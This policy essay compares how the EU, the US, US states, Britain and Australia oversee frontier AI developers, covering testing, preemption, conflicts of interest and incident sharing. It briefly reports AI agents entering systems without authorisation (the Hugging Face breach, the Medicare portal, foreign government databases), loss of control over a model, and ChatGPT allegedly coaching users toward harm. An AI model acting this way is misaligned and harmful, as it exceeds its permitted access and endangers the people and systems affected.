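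The EU has legal power but has struggled to get the models. It took the Commission months to test Mythos after the American government restricted its export, and, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, an anonymous EU official admitted that this could happen again. Using that power also requires expertise. Mondaq explains that a company can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information, but someone at the Office must first recognise that an answer is misleading.

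### Testing before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up pre-release testing for the most capable models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, leads in deciding, using classified tests, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

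The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out a compulsory licence. Its threshold covers only hacking ability, so a model would not qualify for being unusually good at helping people make biological weapons. The 30 days also run up to a planned release, so the arrangement, like a FINRA-style body, would miss models meant only for internal use.

Within weeks, the government was nonetheless deciding which models people could use. It imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took Fable away from the public, and then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials running it. Its author, a former White House staff member, wrote that no one he knew in the administration had any experience with frontier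 AI. He says he is not speaking for OpenAI, but a company waiting for permission to release a model would agree with much of his argument.

CAISI was the obvious place to look for that experience. Transformer reports that its staff seem to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government took it offline, and that its director received a briefing on what the model could do, but that presidential advisers and cabinet members largely settled the matter among themselves. No one in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI. So the United States acted very quickly on a possible danger, but its own experts were only marginally involved in the decision.

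The centre also struggled to keep a director. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, lost its director in early 2025 while staff worried about layoffs (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been acting director since.

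Accounts differ on how much of CAISI's work continued. Hyperdimensional cites reports that officials had ordered its staff to stop work and not to contact other agencies for much of the crisis over Mythos. Transformer's sources said in July that testing and research were going on as before. Both agree that CAISI's influence had shrunk.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd objected within weeks in Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He argued that published findings help outside researchers and that businesses needed CAISI's work on security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He also accepted that the NSA's skills were essential. More recently the White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and attention,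 while critics told the Associated Press that its findings might be softened to suit the industry.

A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million, but the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A larger budget would help with recruiting, but legal protection may matter more, because an expert with other job offers has little reason to join an office that lost two directors in four months.

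The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a different weakness in the order. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If its classified test is badly designed, no outside expert can find the error, and a developer told that its model falls below the threshold has little reason to complain.

### Borrowing expertise

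Governments that cannot hire enough experts can borrow them in several ways, but each tends to make the regulator depend on AI companies in a new way.

The simplest way for an agency to gain expertise is a secondment, in which an employer lends it staff for a fixed period. The June order directed the government to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a programme that recruits technologists for about two years and lets partner companies release staff to take part. An engineer from a developer would readily understand an incident report. But the engineer would expect to go back, which could lead them to favour their employer, and would return knowing rivals' secrets. Barring secondees from files on their own employer would reduce the favouritism but would not protect the secrets, so competitors might respond by telling the agency less. Universities and non-profit groups are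 safer lenders, although many of their researchers depend on developers for access to models.

Britain has relied more on permanent hires from the companies. The AI Security Institute's chief scientist used to lead teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hires bring inside knowledge, but it goes out of date as the companies change their systems. They may also leave. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and another former OpenAI employee, gave up that full-time post at the end of September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Moves from government to the companies are more awkward. The chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research, took a senior job at Anthropic and planned to keep his public post, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a clear conflict of interest.

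When governments hire outside testers, those testers may be partly owned by a company whose models they test. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of tests it made with CAISI to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership*, 2026). Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The tests may be excellent, but an agency that uses them on Meta's models should have someone on staff who can check them.

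The Federation of American Scientists would rather use federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income, and they already have secure buildings and experience with AI and hacking. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense. The centres would also need developers to hand over the models, and many of them work for the Pentagon, which is a large buyer of AI. They would still be much more independent than an auditor chosen by the developer.

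Sharing information between governments is the cheapest option for a country like Australia. The British and American institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, want an international body to monitor AI safety. But developers give Britain their models voluntarily, and one that disliked where its results ended up could stop. Another government can also cut off access, as Washington showed in October when it asked companies to withhold new models from Britain, though it soon reversed the request. Information that the EU obtains with its legal powers would be more dependable. If every government relied on the same British tests, however, they would all miss whatever those tests missed.

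Governments could use AI tools to read the documents. A small team can manage the routine filings without them, so the tools would be useful mainly for raw records, such as the agents' messages from the Hugging Face breach. The outside researchers who used AI to read those messages found it expensive and often unreliable.

The best AI tools also come from the companies under investigation. An official who uploaded Google's records to an OpenAI service would give one developer's secrets to another. A model might also assess its maker's records more leniently than a rival's. An agency could test for this by planting the same omissions in sample reports from several companies and counting how many the tool found in each company's reports. It could also run freely downloadable models on its own computers, which would keep the records private, but the tools would be weaker.

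Financial support can create the same dependence. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab is not a regulator, and the credits will let it do more research. But a regulator that accepted a similar gift would have to consider whether it could lose access to its tools if it fined the donor.

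## Which government should oversee an AI developer?

Britain has some of the best testers of AI models, the EU has the strongest legal powers over companies that sell them, and most of the leading American developers are in California. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), Fu and Phillips-Robins explain a rule economists use, that authority over a subject should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its policies.

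No government answers to everyone affected by how it oversees frontier AI. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the deaths would be outside California. If a badly written Californian law held back a useful model, most of the people who lost out would also live elsewhere. The US government represents more of the people affected in both cases, but it does not answer to people in other countries, such as Australians.

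### The case for the states

Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, argues in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that states are the first to see a problem and can change course quickly. States have moved faster than Congress on frontier developers, with three passing laws while Congress has passed none.

Whether state officials see a problem first depends on the problem. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. State officials are well placed to hear about such cases because the families live in their states. They have no similar source of reports about internal deployment. As far as the public record shows, California's officials learned of the Hugging Face breach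 from OpenAI's public announcement, although the company is headquartered in their state.

States can also try different rules and learn from the results without binding other states. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Its governor had doubts from the start, legislators delayed it, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a milder law that relies mostly on notices. But xAI and the Justice Department had both sued by then, so legislators may have acted as much from fear of losing in court as from what they had learned.

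Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who used to work at Google, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He withdrew his bill on AI safety plans and incident reports after the White House called it unfixable in a short memo, but he plans to reintroduce it. Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Under that division, the federal government would take over most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws cover.

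### An argument from the founding

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argued in his *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) to a House subcommittee that the Constitution gives the federal government sole responsibility for matters that affect the whole country's stability. In his view, states may not step in just because Congress has done nothing, and a state's authority ends at its borders, however large its economy. He noted that under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, New York charged fees on ships passing through its waters, and its neighbours resented paying them.

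Frazier also argued that state rules on training can bind people who never consented to them. A developer cannot afford to train a separate model for each state, so a California rule on training affects everyone who uses the model, including Texans, who cannot vote out California's legislators. Brutus made a similar complaint about distant rulers, though here the distant ruler is another state. Frazier would let the federal government regulate how companies develop models and let states regulate how people use them.

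Legal scholars disagree about whether the Constitution lets states act when Congress has not, and Frazier's footnotes cite Mark Rosen as taking the opposite view. The Supreme Court has also given Frazier little support. In 2023 it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier replies that farmers can afford new pens, whereas training a second frontier model would cost a billion dollars.

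The objection that one state's law shouldn't affect people in other states is fair when the law dictates how to train a model. An early version of New York's bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, and Texans could have lost access to a model as a result. The state laws enacted so far mainly require documents and reports. The quarterly summary OpenAI sends to California doesn't change the model Texans get, and Texans can read the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish.

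The history Frazier cites also supports giving Congress the power to act, but it does not follow that states must do nothing while Congress leaves that power unused. He quotes a complaint that Congress lacked the means to deal with emergencies, which he credits to Jefferson, though his footnote cites a letter Hamilton wrote in 1780. Hamilton wanted a Congress strong enough to act, and the Constitution created one whose laws override conflicting state laws.

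The point about consent still holds despite these objections. California's legislators have little reason to consider the burdens their laws place on other states, and a stricter law would make that a serious problem.

### What Congress has done before

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had used preemption for earlier technologies. They found that Congress usually did so to stop conflicting rules from splitting up a national industry, to restrain a single state, or to make use of federal expertise. It seldom removed state rules without replacing them with a federal rule.

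Vermont is the clearest case of a single state provoking Congress to act. Its law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in 2016, and within a month President Obama had signed a much weaker national standard that overrode it. Food companies worried less about Vermont itself than about the other states considering similar laws, about half of all states.

Two other cases are better models for AI. When states began writing their own rules for nutrition labels in the late 1980s, Congress set strict national rules that states could enforce but not change. For car emissions, Congress overrode the states in 1967 but let California, which had acted first, apply for permission to keep its own standards. Manufacturers found two sets of rules workable. The arrangement also preserved a second expert regulator. California's Air Resources Board later helped force Volkswagen to admit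 its cheating, and it would probably not have had the engineers to do so if Congress had left it no standards of its own.

Conflict between state laws is a weak reason to preempt state regulation of frontier AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins found little conflict in September 2025, a few weeks before California enacted SB 53, and the three laws passed since then share most of their wording. Conflicts do exist in other areas of law. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told Keith's panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

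Expertise is a better reason for federal oversight. Fu and Phillips-Robins expected federal agencies to find it far easier than states to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hires people who can evaluate reactors. That is plausible, though CAISI has since had trouble keeping its directors. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warned that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck.

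### Where preemption stands

No federal statute overrides state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, says a president has no authority to cancel state laws this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

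In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws against fraud and consumer harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). California is suing OpenAI under such laws and could continue its lawsuit, but it would lose the quarterly summaries and incident reports. The state could still punish a company after something went wrong, but it would be less likely to learn of the problem beforehand.

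The most serious bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would replace the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal ones. In several ways the federal rules are stronger, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would apply to each day, unlike California's, so a violation lasting 90 days could cost $90 million.
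- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state official can do that.
- Loss of control over a model would count as a reportable incident, with no mention of injury. On that definition OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to staff and unredacted records. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer sends the state a redacted copy.

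The objection is that states could not add rules of their own. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call (2026) that an earlier draft turned a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". That draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, a period Fiefia called "a lifetime in AI". If a federal office were slow, short of staff or under political pressure, no state could fill the gap.

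Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, and Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and the July version will lapse on 3 January whether or not he does. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too small to override a veto by the president, who wants fewer state rules.

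Someone would also have to decide which laws are weaker. Suppose a federal law required a report within 72 hours but only after an injury, and a state law required one within 15 days even if no one was hurt. Each law would be stricter in one respect, and a developer that preferred to report nothing would have good reason to argue that the state law was weaker. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by comparing each duty separately.

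### California's money

California has a large financial interest in the companies it oversees. Businesses there raised $366 billion in venture capital across all industries between January and August 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for half of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026). AI companies received most of the total. Taxes on stock market gains helped turn a forecast budget deficit of $12.6 billion for the fiscal year into a forecast surplus of $4.5 billion.

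The surplus may not last. The Los Angeles Times' *State analyst warns of devastating budget deficits in California* (2026) reports that in November the state's Legislative Analyst forecast a $2 billion deficit in the next governor's first budget and deficits of more than $15 billion a year after that. A stock market crash in 2027 would roughly double the later deficits. CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) adds that this year's budget relied largely on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health care. An official in Sacramento therefore has reason to worry about investors losing confidence in OpenAI, even without owning shares in it or wanting a job there.

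California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI even though the company matters to the state's budget. His was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he had also been examining Anthropic. This is good evidence that a state can take on such a company, but much weaker evidence that California is as tough as a state with nothing at stake would be.

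California's attorney general, Bonta, is elected separately from the governor and does not have to balance the budget. When he sued, OpenAI had already published much of the evidence, and the public was alarmed. He also sued during a boom, so California has not yet faced the kind of downturn in which state supervisors went easy on banks.

Leniency could also affect the laws a state enacts, not just how it enforces them. Governor Newsom began his 2024 message vetoing a stricter AI safety bill by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He gave other reasons, including that the bill covered only the largest models. But New York, which has far less of the industry, settled on the same maximum fine as California for a first violation, so California's interest can't be the whole explanation. Illinois, which has even less of the industry, added compulsory audits.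 Three states are too few to separate the effect of money from other factors.

A fairer test would compare how several states treat the same developers before and after AI share prices fall. Until someone does this, the risk of capture in California is a reason to give a second regulator the same information, but a poor reason to move all the power to Washington, which has interests of its own. Lau and colleagues report that when Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, the president and vice president pressed the company's directors to reinstate him, and the directors did.

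### People with no vote anywhere that matters

Foreigners affected by American AI can sometimes sue in American courts or hope that American officials share their interests. California's complaint against OpenAI mentions agents entering foreign government databases, according to TheWrap, but any penalties would go to California.

Relying on a company's home government to oversee it can go badly. Before it failed in 2008, Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, collected more than £4 billion from about 300,000 British savers through online accounts called Icesave. Iceland's regulator was mainly responsible for the bank's soundness, and the country's banks had grown to around nine times the size of its economy. Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not cover the savers' losses, and the British government repaid them.

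Alternatively, a government can regulate anyone who sells in its country. The EU's AI Act does this, so a Californian company that offers a model in the EU has to comply wherever it trained the model.

| | European Union | Australia today | What Australia could require of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contact | A representative in the EU, for most foreign developers | None required for AI models | A representative in Australia with authority to answer questions |
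| Documents | Technical file, and risk reports on the most capable models | None specific to AI | A copy of what the company gives the EU |
| Power over a model on sale | Restrict or withdraw it; fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover | General consumer and privacy law | Suspend sales; fines |
| Models used only inside the company | Mostly outside the law | Outside the law | Notice of any intrusion into Australian systems |

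The size of a country's market limits how much it can require of a developer. The EU has about 450 million people and Australia about 28 million. Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in the EU and $250 million in Australia, and complying with a new rule would cost it $500 million a year in either market. The company would comply in the EU and leave Australia. If the rule cost $5 million a year, it would probably comply in both.

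Australia should therefore ask for things that take little extra work to provide, such as the EU documents, which the company has already written. Australia's medicines regulator does something similar when it uses assessments by trusted foreign regulators instead of repeating all the work itself.

Australian courts are willing to apply local law to foreign companies, but within limits. In 2016 the Federal Court fined Valve, an American games company with no office in the country, A$3 million for misleading Australian customers about refunds. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator ordered X, Elon Musk's social network, to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid them from users in Australia, and the court declined to extend an order requiring X to hide them worldwide.

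The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model that was not for sale, so a law covering only products on the Australian market would not have applied to it. But OpenAI sells ChatGPT in Australia. Parliament could make it a condition of selling any AI service there that the company promptly report any case in which its models, including unreleased ones, access an Australian system without authorisation. This would place almost no burden on an honest company. Enforcement would still depend on someone finding out that a company had failed to report an incident.

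### One government collects, others receive

When governments share information, they do not each have to question every developer, but most current arrangements make sharing optional. New York's office, for example, does not have to pass a company's summaries on to anyone.

The FRONTIER Act would come closer to entitling states to developers' reports. A state attorney general could opt in to receive them and could sue to enforce the law. But the state would apparently receive the redacted version, while federal officials could demand the full one. If the attorney general thought a company had removed too much, the Commerce Department would decide whether it had. A federal lawsuit would also suspend a state's case over the same violations, so a weak federal case could delay a strong state one for years. Congress could fix part of this by giving the unredacted reports to states with secure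 facilities, and it could let a judge decide whether a state's case should wait.

Aviation has a more generous system for sharing information with foreign governments. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The country where the aircraft was designed may take part and must supply information on request. It must also send safety warnings to countries whose airlines fly that type.

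The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what this system can and can't do. Within ten days of the first crash, the FAA warned airlines and regulators around the world. Its notice explained how pilots should respond if the nose pitched down, but did not name the software responsible. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU on the 12th, and the FAA not until the 13th. The other governments had incomplete information from the United States, which knew most about the aircraft, but they could act without its permission because they controlled their own airspace.

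An AI version could work the same way. A developer would notify the government whose systems or people its model had harmed, and send a copy to a national office in its own country. That office would have to answer the affected government's questions and warn other countries about the weakness. Each government would keep control over sales in its own market.

Direct notice to an affected country matters because the developer's home government may have its own reasons for delay. If every report went through an American office that had a day to pass it on, the affected country would get it at most a day later, provided the office met its deadline. But the affected country would have no way to enforce that deadline.

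Sharing information with more governments also creates more places for secrets to leak from. Most governments could safely receive an incident notice, which can be short and need not describe how to repeat an attack. But the regulator in the developer's home country would have good reason to share detailed test results on biological weapons or hacking only with governments that have secure facilities and staff who can use the results. Australia, which already exchanges intelligence with the United States and Britain, would have a strong claim to receive them, while many other countries where people use the same models would not.
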